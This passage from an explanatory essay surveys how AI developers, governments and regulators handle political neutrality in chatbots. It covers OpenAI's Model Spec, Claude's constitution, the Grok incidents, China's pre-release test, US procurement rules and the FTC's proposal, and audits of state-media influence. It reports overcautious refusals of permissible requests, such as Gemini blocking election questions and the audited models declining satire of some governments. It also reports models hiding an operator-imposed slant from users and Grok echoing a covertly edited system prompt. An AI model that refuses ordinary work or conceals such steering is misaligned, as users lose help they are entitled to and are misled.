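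When a topic has several sides, OpenAI says the model should give the strongest arguments for each and decide how much space each view gets based on how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. OpenAI doesn't say which matters more when the two conflict, as they do for a popular belief with poor evidence.

### Who can override OpenAI's defaults

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change the rules at the top two levels. The objectivity rule is at the "user" level, so a user or a business that builds on the model can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that objectivity should not change in response to hints about what the user might like. Requiring people to ask for a different factual stance makes the change transparent.

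That works when the user asks for it, but when a business does, the user may never find out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument, with no mention of the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the change, and notes that some kinds of intentional deception break its usage policies.

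A business can also mark its instructions as confidential. The model should then normally refuse to reveal them, but OpenAI ranks revealing confidential information as the worst outcome, below lying. It describes lying as a last resort, needed mainly when someone is trying to trick the model. Still, a user who suspects a slant cannot rely on the model to confirm it.

OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. That is reasonable for restrictions users notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss refunds, but much less so for a hidden political slant, because users have no reason to leave over something they can't see.

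OpenAI makes stronger promises for ChatGPT. It says customisation there should never override any principle above the lowest level, "guideline", except where localisation is needed to comply with the law. It also promises to disclose significant changes, including those that local laws require. However, the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the limit on customisation doesn't protect it. A separate rule against pursuing an agenda does list refusing to discuss controversial topics as a form of steering. Neither rule makes clear what ChatGPT would do in a country that banned a topic by law.

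OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It prefers published rules that people can dispute. It thinks more intelligent models would still need such rules, because intelligence alone cannot determine how to trade one value against another. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should write them. For the February 2025 revision, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but it still decided what to do with their views.

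### How OpenAI's wording has changed

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, already included the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By October 2025 OpenAI had partly relaxed the second. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should now make the case for taxes, and replying that it isn't there to convince anyone counts as a violation. The model may argue for a view when the user asks it to, but it still may not pursue an agenda of its own.

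OpenAI's February 2025 revision put objectivity under a new heading, "Seek the truth together", and told the model not to lecture. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* noted that a user could get help starting a tobacco company without the model raising ethical questions unprompted. The article argued that OpenAI was naive or disingenuous to suggest that a model could supply "important context" without controversy. The revision also included a sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?", which was missing from the objectivity section eight months later. The rules rely heavily on examples to sort topics, so dropping one can change how the model treats a topic even when the rule stays the same.

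OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and businesses can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would prefer.

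The same revision tells the model to make more use of context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how past conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Following both instructions will take some care. If a user has mentioned volunteering for a political party, the model may use that to suggest a free evening for dinner, but it shouldn't use it to choose which arguments about taxes to present.

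Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the chain of command essentially unchanged. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for contested topics, because the disagreements are about questions that fall between clearly settled ones, such as slavery or the shape of the Earth, and clearly open ones, such as tax rates.

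### Anthropic's reliance on the model's judgement

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to stay factually accurate on sensitive subjects and, if asked, to make the best case for most viewpoints. Claude has to judge whether a question has enough consensus to justify a single answer, because the constitution doesn't list which questions do.

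Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to have character traits that the company writes in the first person. In one of them, Claude commits to avoiding strong partisan stances on issues "that I believe are complex" and on which reasonable people can disagree. Under this wording, which issues count as open depends on what Claude believes.

Leaving the classification to Claude's judgment lets it handle questions nobody at Anthropic foresaw, such as an amendment to set the voting age at 17. But outsiders can't look up how Claude will classify a question and have to ask it to find out. If a model has absorbed a political slant from its training text, its sense of what reasonable people dispute may be slanted in the same direction. It would then treat a disputed question as settled and give a one-sided answer. With a written list, critics could at least find the mistake.

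Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about persuasion. Another trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda or political advertising, whereas OpenAI permits most persuasion on request. The two policies differ less than they seem to, because "unduly" still allows an ordinary persuasive essay, and someone has to decide when an essay becomes propaganda.

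Fortune also reports that Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view in a way its supporters would accept as their own. Stray proposed a similar check. Anthropic has also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives". A user who asks for the case against immigration should therefore get it without being pushed to reconsider. Mill would have worried that this user never hears the opposing case, though the user can still ask for it.

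### xAI, Meta and Google

xAI took a different approach from either company in the system prompts it published in 2025. It told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. For current events and disputed claims, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties, and in July 2025 xAI added that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Grok therefore had to seek out varied views in its research but was free to reach a verdict. The prompts did not distinguish topics that deserve one answer from those that deserve several.

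An instruction to distrust the media is a position on which evidence to believe, even though it mentions no party or policy. It could change a model's answer about a disputed fact, such as how many people attended a protest.

Meta's stated aim is the simplest. Its 2025 announcement of Llama 4, quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, says the goal is for the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not to favour some views over others. Meta cited the left-leaning bias of language models as a reason. It did not say which issues count as contentious. "Both sides" also describes many disputes poorly, as the voting-age amendments show. In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a Llama 4 model answering a question about carbon emissions represented only the minority view, which put more weight on the economy.

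A goal announced for one release doesn't bind Meta when it builds later models, or other people who use Llama 4. Anyone can download the model and retrain it, or give it a system prompt that takes a side.

Before the many national votes of 2024, Google restricted the election questions that its assistant Gemini would answer, describing the policy as a precaution. Users who asked about candidates or parties got a message suggesting Google Search instead. The restriction was still in place in early 2025. Because it applied by topic, Gemini could refuse a request for a settled fact just as it refused a request for an opinion.

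OpenAI's reasoning implies that a refusal like this supports the status quo. The refusal is easy to defend if the model often gets polling dates or candidates wrong, because having to use a search engine does a voter much less harm than missing the vote because of a false date. The defence gets weaker as models become more accurate.

### Cases in which users noticed the curation

Most curation leaves no trace that a user could recognise, but Google's did in February 2024. People who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and pictures of America's founders had similar problems. Some users also found that Gemini declined to draw white people. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

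Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. In August 2024, Google began restoring the feature with a newer image model, starting with paying subscribers.

The original aim was sensible, since there is no reason for every generated picture of a doctor to show a white man. The mistake was applying a rule about variety to questions with a historical answer, which is a visual form of false balance.

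The first Grok case involved a much smaller change. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's system prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its internal policies and promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

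One person edited a text file and changed what a widely used model told people around the world, without retraining the model. To do the same, a newspaper owner would need editors and reporters to cooperate, and any of them might object or leak the order.

Users noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated replies. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, the replies would have looked like Grok's ordinary opinion, and the instruction might have stayed in place for months. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often companies or their employees adjust political answers. It is also unclear from screenshots whether anyone believed the replies, and a reply about South African farms under a post about baseball may have persuaded very few people.

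In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's text replies and removed the line.

Many people blamed that line, but when xAI apologised on 12 July, it blamed an update to the code around the model that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok's replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt.

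If xAI's account is right, outsiders could not have found the cause from the published prompt alone, even though the company had begun publishing prompts so that outsiders could check them. A published prompt is only useful as a check if it contains everything the model receives.

Later that month, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said it had not instructed the model to do this. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to say that answers should come from Grok's independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

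## Government requirements and free-speech law

xAI could rewrite Grok's instructions whenever it liked, and so can any other developer unless a government restricts what those instructions contain. China does this directly, by making companies test their chatbots against state values before release. The United States sets conditions on the models its own agencies buy. Its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also proposed treating hidden ideological steering as a way of deceiving customers.

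### China's test before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires companies and users to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with material that many other governments restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

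Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to test for compliance. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies rely on it when they apply to register. It lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of core socialist values, and each company compiles three banks of test questions:

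| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model may refuse at most 15 questions in a sample of 300, so a company can't pass by training it to refuse every question that mentions China. The model has to discuss the political system in a way the state accepts, which is a stronger requirement than censorship alone.

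Companies write the test questions and judge the answers themselves, and the standard has no answer key, so they have to guess what the regulator would accept. A company that fears losing its registration will probably guess cautiously. Only outside audits can show how a model answers questions that its developer left out of the question banks. The standard also requires staff to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The state therefore influences data curation from pretraining onwards.

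### American rules for models the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* gives the full text, which sets two conditions for large language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
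- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

The order's main example of the problem is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, which matches what Gemini did in 2024.

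Because the neutrality condition exempts judgements that users can see, it is partly a disclosure rule. Trump told officials to let vendors meet the disclosure requirement by handing over documents such as the system prompt, the model specification or test results. A vendor might therefore be able to sell an agency a slanted model if it documents the slant.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought is the director of the Office of Management and Budget, and his memorandum is also known as M-26-04. Agencies must obtain at least four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For models that need closer checking, agencies can also ask for:

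- system prompts
- the types of output that filters block
- the results of bias tests, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics
- any changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of another government.

A tester might use a pair of prompts to request arguments for and against lowering the voting age to 16, then compare the quality of the two answers. Other governments' rules would include those of China and American states.

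Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts should treat the requirements as conditions of payment, so an agency can dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The order makes that vendor pay for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Unlike the Chinese standard, the memorandum sets no pass mark. It also omits the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality condition.

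The Department of Energy (2026) put the memorandum into practice in May with a standard contract clause. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, check compliance every year and fix problems at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause does not yet apply to the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, including most of the national laboratories.

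Read literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint conflicts with the truth-seeking requirement. The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a truthful answer puts it at a disadvantage. Officials would presumably read the two conditions together and allow truthful answers. But the clause gives contractors no way to determine which questions are settled, which is also the main gap in OpenAI's Model Spec.

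### The FTC's theory of deception

In the 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market. But in December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on 1 July.

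The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, and a report by the trade publication PPC Land (2026) describe the agency's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
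2. AI companies lead consumers to expect accuracy. Anthropic has called Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", for instance, and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC thinks that selling a model as a tool for solving problems implies the same promise.
3. Consumers rely on that promise. The FTC cites a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.
4. A company therefore misleads its users if it deliberately steers a model towards an objective they did not choose and would not expect. In the FTC's example, a developer secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.
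5. The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law is no defence. If a state law requires deception, federal law overrides it.

Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. Companies may also steer a model as they like if they disclose it, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

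The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law is a 2024 Colorado act that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. According to PPC Land, xAI sued over the act in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement. The legislature then replaced the act with a revised version that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC believes the new version could still push developers to distort accurate answers in order to avoid unequal results for different groups.

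The theory is most convincing when the slant is hidden. For example, OpenAI's rules let a business instruct the AI to oppose affirmative action without disclosing the instruction. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) criticised parts of the proposal but agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it unexpected objectives.

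The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted the FTC to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) recommends that companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. That would be feasible when a model searches the web and cites its sources, but much harder when the answer comes from pretraining, because developers often can't trace such an answer to particular documents.

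The FTC's evidence is weaker than its theory. The figure on fact-checking suggests that people trust AI answers, but not that they expect political neutrality or that any company has secretly steered them.

### The replies to the FTC

Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous head of the FTC, explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the legal argument is narrower than the rhetoric around it, because it covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company could sell a "woke" chatbot as long as it did not claim or imply that the chatbot was something else.

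The FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in ordinary marketing, so a company that never mentions politics could still break the law by failing to disclose a slant. Moriarty compares this with *International Harvester*, an older case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implies it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected that argument because it would expand the idea of deception "virtually without limits". They instead treated the sale as unfair, which required evidence of injury.

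Other critics think the FTC would have to judge political content even on the narrow reading. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, argue that the agency would need to compare a company's stated ideology with its model's design and answers. Their think tank, the R Street Institute, favours free markets, and they share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. But they distinguish a state forcing an ideology on developers from a developer choosing one. They compare AI to video games, which can express political values without announcing them before the sale.

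*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) cites a precedent from 2004, when activists asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The agency's chairman declined because nobody could assess the slogan without evaluating the news itself. In the cases the paper describes, the FTC acted on claims about the content of publications only when the claims were easy to check and concerned health. In 1967, for example, it ruled against a publisher that had advertised a book as a way to prevent most diseases.

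This objection is strong when the FTC would have to decide whether an answer about race or history is accurate, but weaker when it can check a company's claim against the company's own documents. Suppose a company advertises that its model favours no candidate, while its system prompt tells the model to favour one. The FTC could compare the two texts without judging the candidates. Szóka and colleagues accept that secretly sponsored product recommendations can be deceptive, and a secret political instruction seems similar. But courts give less protection to commercial speech, and Szóka and colleagues argue that speech can't be commercial without an economic motive. If they are right, the FTC is wrong that motives are irrelevant, and a slant that a company adds out of conviction would be harder to punish than one it adds for money.

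The broadest objections come from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their joint *Comments* (2026). They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a disclaimer. They also point out that the FTC's examples, such as correcting injustices and promoting "so-called 'equity'", all come from one side of American politics. A later FTC could use the same power against models it thought misrepresented climate science or vaccine safety.

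They also argue that the FTC has no neutral model to restore, because developers have to make value judgements during post-training. This is a good reply to the phrase "truthful outputs", which suggests that a model has correct answers until a state law interferes with them. The argument doesn't help a company that has broken a specific promise, because the FTC doesn't need to know what a neutral model would have answered to show that the company lied.

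The FTC's argument against state laws also looks weak. As Moriarty points out, a company can obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling users how Colorado's law has affected its model. The FTC says only that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and it doesn't show that any existing state law conflicts with federal law.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners in asking the FTC to withdraw its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. A final version would create no new legal duties by itself, since it would only announce how the agency intends to apply existing law. Companies might still change their models to avoid an investigation, and no court reviews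 voluntary changes.

### Duties of balance on broadcasters and newspapers

American law once required some private companies to present several sides. From 1949, the Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. In 1964, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who asked for free time to reply. The Supreme Court upheld his right to that time in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The justices reasoned that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government can require license holders to share theirs. They put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters, much as some philosophers defend free speech for the sake of listeners.

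Five years later the Court rejected a similar duty for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had criticised Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and a Florida law entitled him to a free reply in the paper. Tornillo's lawyers argued that a few owners now controlled the press, so ordinary people could no longer answer back. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices took that concern seriously but still struck down the law. They held that the government cannot tell editors what to print, and they worried that editors would avoid controversy if covering it meant giving away space.

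AI companies are more like the *Herald* than the radio station. They don't need a scarce public frequency, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model. A few companies dominate the market, but *Tornillo* suggests that concentrated ownership is not enough to justify requiring balance. American courts would therefore probably reject a law requiring every chatbot to present both sides.

The fairness doctrine also gives a practical reason for caution. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987 after concluding that it made stations avoid controversial subjects. An AI company can avoid a subject even more easily by training its model to refuse, as Google did with election questions.

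Britain still imposes a duty of this kind on broadcasters. Its regulator, Ofcom, requires "due impartiality" on matters of political controversy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time or treat a well-established fact as open. Broadcasters can also achieve balance across a series of linked programmes. These rules suggest that a legal duty of balance need not produce false balance. But Ofcom judges programmes that everyone can watch, whereas a chatbot gives millions of private answers, and a regulator could check only a sample of them. Britain also does not impose the duty on newspapers.

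### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

The most relevant recent Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The states had passed these laws partly because their politicians thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis. However, the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

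The same reasoning would seem to protect a developer that writes a specification and trains a model to follow it. But the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether a platform is still expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to an AI and no person makes the judgements. A slant that a model picked up unintentionally from web text might therefore get less protection than one the company wrote into its specification.

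The FTC would excuse accidental errors and pursue deliberate steering, but deliberate choices have the strongest case for protection under *Moody*. The FTC would therefore need to show that it was punishing a false claim to customers rather than the editorial choice itself.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge questioned whether chatbot output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, following long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court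 decided the question.

*Garcia* is weak authority because it is an early ruling by one trial judge, and it left open whether chatbot answers are speech. If they were not, and users had no right to receive them, Congress could require models to give official views on any subject. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners argue that users' rights do not depend on who or what is speaking. Relying on users' rights seems better than relying on the company's, since it would also protect access to answers that no employee wrote or approved.

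### Why a government has more freedom as a buyer

A government that buys a model is mostly deciding how to do its own work. An agency that commissions a leaflet on how to register to vote can insist on accurate, nonpartisan text without having to fund a rival leaflet. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning services on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. Nobody had to take the money, and doctors could still say what they liked outside the projects.

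The First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. It did so because the requirement controlled what the groups said on their own behalf, not just how they spent the government's money. The Department of Energy can therefore specify how the model it pays for answers questions, but it probably can't require the vendor's consumer chatbot to answer the same way.

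The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accept that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, but they object to applying the same ideas to everyone else through the FTC.

The separation may be hard to maintain in practice because AI companies usually build many products on one expensive base model. If a vendor changes that model's training to win a federal contract, the public gets the changes too. A vendor that meets the conditions with a separate system prompt can leave its other products unchanged. Agencies could encourage this by testing only the version they use.

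### Whether a demand for neutrality is an official view

A law could require AI models to give both sides on whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote without imposing an official view on the voting age. But someone has to decide which questions the law covers, and a government that makes those decisions can use them to favour one side.

Executive Order 14319 lists the incorporation of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism into AI as part of the problem it addresses. Some of these concepts involve factual questions. For example, researchers who study whether people have unconscious biases, and how much those biases affect behaviour, disagree about the results. If the order only stops a model from bringing up unconscious bias in unrelated answers, it is close to neutral. If it leads vendors to train models to deny or avoid the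 idea, users will get an official view on a disputed factual question.

One way to test a neutrality rule is to swap the political sides and see whether its wording still works. The Energy Department's clause passes because it protects every party and viewpoint equally. The executive order fails because it names only one side's ideas, and the FTC's proposal also fails, judging by its examples. China's Measures fail too, but they are not meant to be neutral.

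A vendor that fails the Chinese test can't register its service, while an American vendor that ignores the executive order loses federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else. The Chinese test therefore gives the government much more power over vendors. But the officials who enforce the Energy Department's even-handed clause work for the administration that wrote the order, so a vendor deciding how its model should discuss unconscious bias will probably read both the clause and the order.

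## Audits of how models treat governments and their critics

Governments can also influence models that they neither regulate nor buy. Several audits, which put the same questions to deployed models and compare the answers, have looked for that influence in what models say about governments and in whether they will help a government's critics. A state's official view can enter a model by three routes:

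- legal command, when a government orders developers to make their models state or avoid certain positions, as China does
- company caution, when a developer trains a model to stay out of trouble without any order to do so, and the model ends up avoiding criticism of some governments
- training text, when a state controls what people publish and a model then learns from the result.

On the third route nobody chooses the view for the model. The state chose it for newspaper readers, and the developer collected the newspapers.

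### State media in the training text

The most thorough evidence on training text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They ran six studies, five of them on China, because no single test could trace a newspaper article all the way to a commercial model's answer.

The researchers began with about 730,000 articles that they could tie to the Chinese state. Most were newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the rest came from an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to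 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked official websites would still collect most of the matching documents.

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues gave five such models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. They had probably seen the state's text in training, but this test doesn't show whether they adopted its point of view.

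Only one of the six studies controlled what a model was trained on. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. Each version then got the same English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects, so the result was not simply due to training on more Chinese text or more Chinese news. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country and not an autocracy, whereas the original model had called it autocratic.

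The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The state's articles also came last in the model's training, and text from late in training tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely this resembles the training of a commercial model.

They therefore looked for a side effect observable from outside. The small model had changed most in Chinese and in languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from the same sort of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about China in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which had been translated, and chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time.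 For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. On questions about China, with an AI model as judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

In a comparison of 37 countries whose official languages few people speak elsewhere, models' tilt towards the government in the local language was stronger where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China. National pride may explain part of the tilt, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does. But if pride were the whole explanation, models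 should favour Norway in Norwegian about as much as they favour Turkmenistan in Turkmen.

This is still a correlation. Where journalists face prison, ordinary people also write less criticism, so the tilt may come from missing criticism as much as from scripted news. Waight and colleagues count both as effects of state control, but a developer can only remove copies of scripted news, not collect criticism that people were afraid to write.

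By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, companies had essentially retired the models in it, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, the researchers report that GPT-5.5 also shows the link with press freedom, this time across 38 countries.

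According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models in the rerun of the memory test completed more of the state's phrases than older models did. But some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them replies up to four times as long, and counted a match anywhere in the reply.

None of these comparisons shows which answer was accurate. An answer in Chinese could be more favourable because the English one was unfair. The researchers could not identify all the text that the Chinese state had influenced, or observe a commercial model trained without any of it. A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English first, but the state-influenced text would still be in the training data.

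Even with these limits, the results suggest that a developer cannot stay neutral by leaving the training text alone. State media are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government planned to influence models this way, though governments now have a reason to try.

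### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

A model can also decline to help a government's critics, regardless of how it answers questions about the government. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed posts at Meta, tested ten models from six companies for this. Meta funds the trust that pays for the Board, and one of the models was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research.

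The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes two requests for critical material. In one, researchers told the model that there was a protest in a country and asked for a flyer criticising a target there. In the other, they asked for a satirical limerick. The targets in each country were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. The researchers made every request five times.

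The Board chose five restrictive countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The five permissive places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 27.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

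The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google built both Gemini models, but only one has a gap, so a single company policy on foreign governments is an unlikely explanation. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons for refusing are not a reliable account of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for flyers about Xi, sometimes adding that it made no such material about any political leader, but it made all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

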